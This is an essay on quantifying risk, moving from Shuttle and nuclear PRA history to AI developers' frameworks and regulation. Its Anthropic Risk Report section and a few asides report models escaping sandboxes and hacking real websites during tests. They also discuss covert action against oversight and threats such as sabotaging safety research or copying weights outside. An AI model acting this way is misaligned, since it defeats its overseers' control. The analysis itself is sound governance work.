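A study of the Shuttle's heat shield in the early 1990s came close to predicting the loss of Columbia. It attributed about 10% of the vehicle's risk to the black tiles on its underside, and 85% of that to only 15% of the tiles, so inspectors could check those first. It also found that foam insulation falling from the external fuel tank could damage the tiles. The tank and the tiles belonged to different NASA centres, so neither centre was in charge of the whole problem. NASA was still flying with the foam a decade later,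 when a piece of it hit a panel on the edge of Columbia's wing, rather than a tile, and caused the loss of the vehicle.

### The first flights in hindsight

In 2011, Hamlin, in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest Shuttle risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, using everything engineers had learned in 30 years. The first flight in 1981 had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. By 2011 the figure was 1 in 90. (A newspaper report from that year, which Pearlman (2011) quotes in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen.)

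These estimates may be somewhat too high. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger would have been only 8%. NASA could have been that lucky, but analysts who know what destroyed two Shuttles may give those causes too much weight.

The estimates make it possible to judge how well a careful PRA would have done at the time. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) recalculated the risk of the first flight without what the two accidents had taught engineers about boosters and debris. The estimate fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They also calculated that a detailed PRA done just before Challenger would have understated the risk by a factor of about five. On Hamlin's figures, the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

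John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He was right that NASA could not have known the risk was 1 in 10, but it had plenty of evidence that 1 in 100,000 was wrong.

A planner could also have estimated the risk from the record of other rockets. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, or about 1 in 11, which is close to Hamlin's figure for the first Shuttle flight. The match is partly luck, since most of those rockets carried no crew and some were launched after that flight. But a planner can look up such a base rate in an afternoon, and it includes causes of failure that nobody has thought to model.

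Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to a PRA for unknown causes. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a hurry, the initial risk was about 10 times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was 3 times. For Delta, which reused proven technology, the two were almost equal. A margin therefore makes most sense for new designs built under time pressure, as most frontier AI models are.

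It is less clear how quickly the extra risk disappears. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve on which a vehicle's risk halves about every 40 flights, because engineers fix each problem as it appears. For the Shuttle, that curve implies a fall of more than a third over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement until after Challenger. The risk of losing the crew later rose by about 80% in late 1998, the year of NASA's most optimistic PRA, because a change in how NASA applied the tank's foam produced more debris.

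### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study addressed a problem much like Apollo's, but its analysts published their results. Led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they examined two American plants in detail. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would then fail. They also estimated how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would reach.

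The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most melts would kill few people or none, so the estimated chance of mass deaths was far lower. The study's summary put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people at about one in a million for 100 reactors, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The study also changed engineers' view of the main dangers. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, but the analysts found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk.

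In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its error ranges. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary as a poor description of the full report. But the group supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979 and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

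Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. But Benjamin and colleagues blame the accident mainly on poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the study left out when it estimated how often emergency cooling would fail.

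The accident's investigators recommended using PRA more, and the NRC gradually did so. In 1995, the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the state of the art allowed, to complement fixed engineering requirements.

### Core melts since 1975

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the study estimated. If the study had been right, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American designs and only Three Mile Island is in the United States.

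The result also depends on how an analyst counts. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting each core separately gives five meltdowns, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. The first two accidents both came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 for that period. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was probably 4 to 10 times the study's estimate.

Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as the only one of the three accidents that came from a known risk, which would make the rate from known causes one in 15,000, close to the study's figure. That classification seems generous, because although everyone knew that tsunamis hit Japan, the wave was more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for. They acknowledge that some people would call the risk underappreciated, but argue that one cannot tell from a single accident whether the risk was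 underappreciated or the plant was just very unlucky.

The tsunami flooded backup generators that would otherwise have kept the cooling running. Analysts who omit such an event can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. If a flood that cuts outside power and drowns both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the true risk is about 100 times as high, and analysts would not find the mistake by collecting more accurate data on the generators.

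### How much analysis the NRC requires now

According to the NRC, an American company that wants approval for a standard reactor design under Part 52 of its regulations must describe a PRA of that design. An applicant for a combined construction and operating licence must describe a PRA of the particular plant. The designer therefore produces the first risk numbers while the reactor is still only a design, and the licence applicant revises them for the actual plant.

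According to the NRC, a new set of rules called Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, giving companies another way to license a reactor. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, describes the new route as voluntary and says that PRA is central to it, whereas under the older rules PRA largely complements other analysis. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advises applicants to start work on PRA early, because delays in that work could cancel out the time the rule is meant to save.

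But Part 53 does not require a full PRA. The eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* allows each commercial plant to use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The other evaluations suit a simple design for which a full PRA would be impractical. An earlier draft allowed a simpler evaluation only for designs whose worst accident would expose people nearby to no more than a small dose of radiation.

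The NRC is still working out what the alternatives require. It took comments until 21 September 2026 on draft guidance for staff who review both kinds of analysis. In August it reissued its guide on acceptable PRAs for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The guide is on a three-year trial so that the NRC can test the advice on real applications.

A separate NRC proposal would base how much study a reactor's site needs on the radiation dose people could receive if nothing reduced the release. Like the software rule for medical devices, it assumes that the safeguards fail. A small reactor far from its site boundary would need less study of local hazards than a large one, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of an accident first.

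Politics also explains some of these changes. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the order directed the agency to focus on encouraging new nuclear power, and that the NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. Another NRC rule, from October, lets companies rely on earlier approvals of a design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The new flexibility is therefore weak evidence that less analysis is enough for safety, and the reactors that will use it do not yet have a track record.

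### What carries over to AI

In both fields, quantitative analysis drew attention to neglected weaknesses, including the Shuttle's boosters and foam and small leaks in reactors. The estimates of total risk were much less reliable. They were far too high for Apollo and too low for the Shuttle and for reactors, so these cases don't provide a standard correction for AI risk estimates.

NASA and the NRC both stopped supporting risk estimates they had commissioned. The NRC did so after independent reviewers had published specific objections, and it kept the method. NASA abandoned the method, though it would have done better to replace the cautious inputs in the Apollo estimate with best estimates and recalculate. If an AI developer drops a risk estimate, outsiders can reasonably ask which input was wrong and what the corrected figure is.

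Jones goes further and blames the Shuttle's dangerous design on the decision to end risk analysis during Apollo. The Shuttle had no launch escape system, and its crew sat beside the fuel tank and boosters instead of above them. A PRA during planning might have exposed the danger of these choices while they were still easy to change. But Jones also says NASA had to promise low launch costs to save the programme, and it later overrode booster data it had. An unwelcome estimate might therefore not have changed the design.

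Two famous cases are a poor sample. People study them because disasters followed, and NASA can't be compared with a similar agency that kept its risk analysis and flew a similar vehicle. The British regulator's experience with offshore platforms is a counterexample, because companies there used reassuring numbers to resist improvements. Like aircraft, the Shuttle and reactors also had stable designs and parts that engineers could test one by one, which AI models lack. Criminals who misuse AI look for the weakest safeguard, but neither field's main accidents involved an attacker who did this.

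The organisations' behaviour may be more relevant to AI than their error rates. A developer under pressure to release a model has much the same reason NASA had to replace an alarming failure rate with a more convenient one.

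## What AI developers, standards and regulators do at each stage

Standards, laws and companies' own safety policies can set in advance what a developer must assess and when, which can make it harder to replace an alarming number with a convenient one. As of late 2026, most of them are stricter about when developers assess risk than about how they express the result. The developer of a leading model usually has to assess it before release and review the assessment afterwards, but can give the result in words, scores or probabilities.

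### Standards for the whole life cycle

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into governing (setting policies and responsibilities), mapping (identifying risks in context), measuring, and managing (deciding what to do). Measurement can be quantitative, qualitative or mixed. NIST advises organisations to test a system before release and regularly during operation. It warns that measuring a risk early may give a different result from measuring it late, because some risks stay hidden until the system changes. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is high or low.

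That last warning applies to most of the risks a developer lists during planning, when it can measure very little. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework to the largest models. Its minimum steps include tracking important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". Developers should also update the main parts of the assessment at every go/no-go decision, especially before a major stage or investment.

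One example is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. During planning, a developer could record that it has no way to estimate the likelihood of this, rather than leave the risk out because it hasn't been measured. The entry could also name the person responsible and list the evidence that would help. The developer would then have to review the entry when it decides whether to start training, and again when it decides whether to release the model.

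The profile also tells developers to set risk tolerances and repeats NIST's advice to stop development safely when a risk is unacceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which risks are unacceptable.

The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI, and one of its annexes maps risk management tasks to the life cycle. Under ISO 31000, analysts choose the level of detail according to the purpose of the analysis, the information available and the resources. A value-of-information calculation weighs the same considerations numerically. Neither standard specifies when the information is good enough to justify a numerical estimate, so a developer could comply with either verbal ratings or a probabilistic risk assessment.

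### Planning: setting limits before the model exists

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run, because some safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the model, take a long time to build. It also argues that a team working long before release is under less commercial pressure to compromise.

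In this scheme, planners identify the known risks, build risk models and set a risk tolerance. They then translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a *key risk indicator*, which measures the hazard (for example, by a benchmark score), and one for a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, development must stop until the control indicator has reached its own.

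Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and strength of safeguards) determine the third. Let $T$ be the tolerated annual probability of some harm, $R$ the probability without safeguards at a given level of capability, and $e$ the fraction of that risk that the safeguards remove. The developer needs

$$(1-e)\,R \le T \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \ge 1 - \frac{T}{R}$$

Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that does $500 million of damage. If the risk model estimates a 4% chance for an AI system that solves 60% of a hacking benchmark, the safeguards must remove 75% of the risk. If it estimates a 10% chance for a system that solves 80% of the benchmark, they must remove 90%. A developer whose best safeguards remove 80% of the risk can work out during planning that it must not train a system for which the yearly chance without safeguards exceeds 5%.

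$R$ is the difficult input. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a benchmark score to a probability of harm is still hard, and the cyber study's 200-fold ranges support this. A threshold can also go out of date. Their example, which they call fictional, requires a certain level of security once a model scores 60% on Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% by October 2025. The proposal allows for this, because developers keep measuring the indicators during training and use open-ended red-teaming to look for risks that the planners missed. If they find one, they revise the risk model and the thresholds, so the order of work makes sense even if the first numbers are poor.

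Campos and colleagues would prefer to express the risk tolerance as a probability and a loss. For now, they accept a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do.

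Existing rules tend to put numbers on severity but describe likelihood in words. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, so an annual chance of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 100,000 might both qualify, depending on the reader. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gave no tolerated probability.

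*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best company on each criterion |
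|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last column shows that companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but that nobody in the industry yet has a good model for risk analysis.

These scores warrant some caution. The study, by the non-profit SaferAI, scores companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, which several of the study's own authors helped write. A company that manages risk well in another way would therefore score badly. The scores also measure written commitments rather than practice, and some of those commitments have changed; Anthropic, for example, has since rewritten its policy. The result on tolerances is harder to dismiss, since anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. In summer 2026 the Future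 of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also called for quantitative thresholds.

SB 53 may discourage companies from setting numerical risk limits. As Stelling and colleagues note, the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. It is much easier to show that a developer has broken a promise to keep a probability below 1% a year than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

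Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. These duties include defining measurable tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and forecasting when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers can do both during planning, and should get better with practice because they will learn within a year or two whether each forecast was right.

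### Training: thresholds and trigger points

Signatories of the Code also run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they choose in advance. A trigger can be an amount of computing power, a period of time or a change in who has access to the model. Campos and colleagues recommend testing both after a set increase in computing power and at fixed intervals, because better tools and prompts can make a model more capable even after training ends.

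Developers usually compare the results with capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, includes tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

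A capability threshold works much like a severity category in aviation, because both use a quick classification to decide how much more analysis a hazard gets. A developer whose model scores far below the threshold can skip the harder task of estimating how much harm the capability would cause. This saves work, but an early misclassification can be dangerous, as Boeing's was with the 737 MAX.

OpenAI has gone furthest towards regular reviews between stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presented safety cases as an aspiration. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced them and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Such reviews are mostly voluntary so far. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must explain how it reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or use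 it extensively inside the company. The law has no such requirement for the decision to start or continue a training run, although an unreleased model can escape its sandbox, as one of OpenAI's did.

### Pre-release testing: estimates in almost any form

The legal requirements are most demanding just before release. A signatory to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. It builds risk models from scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art, and then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a matrix with percentages on one axis and euros on the other.

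One company could therefore report a risk as "unlikely, high impact" and another as "0.1–1% a year, €1–10 billion", and both would comply. Allowing estimates in words is sensible where nobody can defend a number, but the European Commission's AI Office, which receives the reports, cannot tell from these two which model is riskier.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI present some of this evidence as a safety case. Google DeepMind reviews the case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level, and in 2025 it extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Stelling and colleagues write that a safety case usually argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

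The first argument needs only a capability test, but no developer can use it once its model passes the test. Campos and colleagues expect developers to need positive evidence of safety from then on, and wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet provide strong evidence of this for language models. The second argument is the most promising one to quantify, because a developer can measure how often a filter or a monitor fails.

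Developers also save effort by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues from a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) Anthropic had rated as very low. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties. The FAA accepts a similar argument for aircraft systems that closely resemble approved ones. But the argument depends on the earlier rating, and three weeks after the *System Card*, Anthropic raised its general rating of this risk to "low".

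### High-risk systems under the AI Act

European law is more specific about narrow systems that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applications. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to manage risk throughout the life cycle. They must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what they learn from monitoring the system in operation. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the law leaves providers to decide what level is acceptable.

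Providers can test at any time during development but must test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. For a recruitment tool, a provider might decide during planning that it may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants. By the $3/n$ rule, testing the tool on 300 qualified applications without a wrong rejection would show this with 95% confidence, and an employer has thousands on file. The provider can set a numerical threshold because the tool does one task and its failures are easy to count. General-purpose models do many tasks and their failures are harder to count, so the Code of Practice is looser.

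Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the duties have not begun. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A company planning such a product now can still set its thresholds before training, when they can influence the design.

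### Internal use and public release

Developers still have obligations once people are using the model. Under SB 53, large developers send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state does not prescribe a form for these summaries either.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. OpenAI keeps its wider internal practices, including those that go beyond the law, in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. A regulator that reads only the *Frontier Governance Framework* would therefore learn less about the risk from unreleased models.

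Anthropic covers this period more fully, in the periodic Risk Reports that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the interval between reports as three to six months. The 186-page August report describes two unreleased models. One of them, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily. The report assesses risks as of 15 July, a month before publication.

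### How Anthropic combines its ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section assesses whether a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative. Anthropic bases its assessment on eight claims. The report distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear in many kinds of situation, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

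| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities (they can act against oversight without detection) | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
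| 6. Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of threats is complete enough | "Sufficient" |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

The structure behind the claims is quantitative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, explains that Anthropic splits the naturally arising risk into three kinds of misalignment (known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent) and factors each one:

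$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P(\text{occurs})_i \times (\text{expected harm if it occurs})_i \times (\text{fraction not mitigated})_i$$

This formula is the same kind as the one in the cyber study, but with words in place of most of the numbers. Mowshowitz accepts it as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he does not know how anyone would measure its parts.

The words allow a wide range of risk estimates. For unknown pervasive misalignment, if "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means that Anthropic would prevent 60% of the harm, the first and last factors multiply to 0.4%. If the words mean 10% and 50%, which is also reasonable, the product is 5%, more than twelve times as much.

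A second difficulty is how the claims support one another. Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four arguments. Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", experiments with deliberately bad training make it "somewhat unlikely", the training of these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely", and the alignment tests make it "unlikely". Together they become "very unlikely". To see how that could work, suppose that the starting probability is 50%, that "unlikely" evidence alone would lower it to 20%, and that "somewhat unlikely" evidence alone would lower it to 40%. If the four arguments are independent, their odds multiply:

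$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{36}$$

which is a probability of 2.7%. But they are unlikely to be independent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic itself notes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, because a model that could hide its behaviour would also look safe in tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the four arguments would then be worthless. The probability becomes $0.9 \times 2.7\% + 0.1 \times 50\%$, or 7.4%. Two-thirds of the remaining risk now comes from one shared assumption, which suggests that Anthropic would gain more from testing Claim 1 than from adding a fifth argument.

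Claim 6 has a similar problem. Mowshowitz argues that pervasive misalignment would be unknown only if Anthropic had failed to notice it, which would leave the company badly placed to mitigate it. He also rejects Claim 7. The report lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model to outside computers, and he thinks ruling these out does not rule out others. Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for scenarios nobody has thought of would have required Anthropic to put a number on the risk from routes not on its list.

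### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" in February and "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, the claims about naturally arising risk imply "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before. He also points out that the overall rating cannot be below "low", because Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at that level.

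The uncertainty came from incidents in which, SiliconANGLE reports, three of Anthropic's models carried out cyber attacks during internal tests. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. That is about one attack per 47,000 opportunities. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The rate is of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe, but the failure to notice is directly relevant to Claims 1 and 5, which depend on Anthropic's monitoring.

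Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the risks were still low, but not as low as before. The rating changed by one word, so a 10% rise in risk would look the same as a tenfold rise. The rating also combines the size of the risk with uncertainty about it. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" when it repeated the new rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With a numerical range, the company could have shown whether its best estimate had risen or only the upper end of the range.

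Verbal ratings are also easy to get wrong without anyone noticing. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. The mistake was harmless, but the summary gave readers no figure to check the rating against.

### Outside review

Most of this assessment comes from the company that sells the models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review. Mowshowitz reports that the trust did not request one for the August report. That report does include a review by Claude, which raised some useful doubts about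 the alignment tests, but this is a weak substitute for an independent review because Claude was assessing the case for its own safety.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

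METR had much better access for the second review, on the automation of AI research. This was also the risk for which Anthropic had something close to a numerical threshold, "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but said it was less confident in this judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

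Both positions can be right, because a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. The disagreement shows that a numerical threshold settles little while the measurement is rough. If a developer estimates that AI has multiplied its pace of research by 1.7, give or take 30%, the true figure lies between 1.2 and 2.2, and the developer can defend saying either that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. Mowshowitz expects companies in this position to reword a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and Anthropic had updated this one since its previous report. Campos and colleagues would have developers compare the upper end of the estimate with the threshold, so 2.2 would count as a crossing until better evidence lowered it.

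## The case for deferring detailed quantification, premise by premise

Better evidence usually arrives with time, which gives developers a respectable reason to put off detailed risk estimates. The argument for waiting goes like this:

1. Early in a system's life, the information for credible numbers is missing.
2. Detailed quantification is costly.
3. Early decisions need only screening and ranking.
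4. Analysts can produce the numbers later, before anyone makes a decision that needs them.
5. Early numbers mislead people.

Developers should therefore assess risks qualitatively first and quantify them later, where a decision is close.

No single author defends this whole argument. The combination of premises and the conclusion are a reconstruction, but most of the premises have supporters. Nancy Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, gives missing information as one reason early likelihood ratings are unreliable. Barrett and Baum point out that quantitative models are harder to build than purely logical ones because they need more data or more assumptions. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) comes close to the premise about screening. It advises providers of high-risk AI to complete the whole process once early in development and to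 use the findings to set how thorough later rounds should be. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, found that researchers often cite badly made estimates of threats to humanity even though better ones exist. The premise that detailed quantification can wait is more often assumed than argued, but any rule that requires a full assessment only shortly before release depends on it.

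Not all of these people accept the conclusion. Leveson sees problems in judging the likelihood of unsafe software behaviour even late in development. Touzet and colleagues also warn about misleading numbers, but they still want at least some quantification of AI risk.

### Missing information

Leveson argues that engineers decide early, when little of the design exists, where to concentrate their safety work. Records of earlier systems are of limited help, because engineers usually build a new system when the old ones are no longer good enough. Asking experts doesn't fully solve the problem either, because, as Jackson and colleagues note, experts struggle to give informed judgements without test results or incidents to start from. The problem is worse for AI, because even a complete plan for a model (its data, structure and computing power) doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do.

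Missing information rules out precise numbers, but analysts can still estimate wide ranges. Touzet and colleagues recommend expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation for this situation. A wide range can be enough to make a decision, as it was for the $5 million safeguard in the earlier example.

A defender of waiting can reply that the range may be wrong. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from too little data, from approximation error, which comes from a model that simplifies reality. A range often covers only estimation error. Their example is a risk model that treats phishing attacks as independent trials. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures and improve the 101st attempt, so the model understates the chance of an eventual breach, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Analysts who start early are more likely to have left out a factor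 such as this learning.

Some information also disappears over time. To estimate how much harm AI adds, analysts need to know the baseline rate at which attackers succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this rate to become harder to measure as attackers build AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't see, until the only way to measure it is to recruit volunteers for an uplift study. Analysts therefore have good reason to wait for more information before estimating what a planned model will do, but they shouldn't delay estimating the baseline for the same reason.

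### Cost and reuse

Better estimates take more work. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating the probability of existential catastrophe for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility (how easy they are to apply). Seth Baum, who summarises his reply in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, noticed that the methods that did well on the other criteria did badly on accessibility, and concluded that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis. In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but thought that their field could easily improve on both.

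The ransomware estimate took about 150 expert hours. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would cost $30,000, very little compared with a $20 million safeguard. Qualified people are harder to recruit than to pay for, since only nine of the 43 specialists approached for that study took part.

Murray and colleagues respond to the objection that quantification takes too much expert time by pointing out that an analyst can update the estimate for a new AI model just by running the benchmarks. If one risk model serves six AI models, the experts spend 25 hours on each instead of 150, so starting early spreads their work over more models. This works only while the risk model stays valid. Benchmarks stop being informative when AI systems solve nearly all the tasks, and Jackson and colleagues warn that structural choices, such as which variables to include, are difficult to revisit. A developer that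 rushes those choices during planning may have to repeat the exercise.

Much of the benefit of a risk model comes before the laborious work of fully quantifying it, though. According to Jackson and colleagues, building the model already clarifies assumptions, exposes gaps in the evidence and identifies bottlenecks in an attack. A developer can draw a diagram and estimate rough ranges for every serious risk, and save the experts' time for the one or two where a decision depends on more detailed estimates.

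### Decisions before training

Developers can make many early decisions without numbers. Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only when it affects a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. This seems right, but few AI safeguards have no downside. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some students and doctors, so the developer has to know roughly how much risk the filter removes.

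The decision to train a large model is the clearest exception. Suppose a company expects to earn $300 million from a new model, and its planners rate the risk of misuse as "moderate". If "moderate" could mean an expected loss of either $30 million or $3 billion, the rating doesn't help them decide whether to go ahead. By the time tests can narrow the range, the company has spent the money and wants to earn it back. Campos and colleagues hope to avoid this commercial pressure by doing most risk work during planning. Leveson similarly argues for early safety work in general, because controls added late are expensive, disrupt schedules and usually work less well.

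Screening can also discard the wrong risks. Leveson compared the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with an analysis using STPA, a method that looks for failures of control. Official assessments of this kind usually rate failures one at a time. Losing the altitude reading or the heading alone may be tolerable. A crew that loses both in bad visibility could easily crash, but screening would discard both failures because neither looks serious enough. Adding probabilities wouldn't be enough to solve this, since an analyst could also give each failure a low probability. Leveson proposes rating hazards, such as flying too close to the ground, and then looking for every combination that could cause them.

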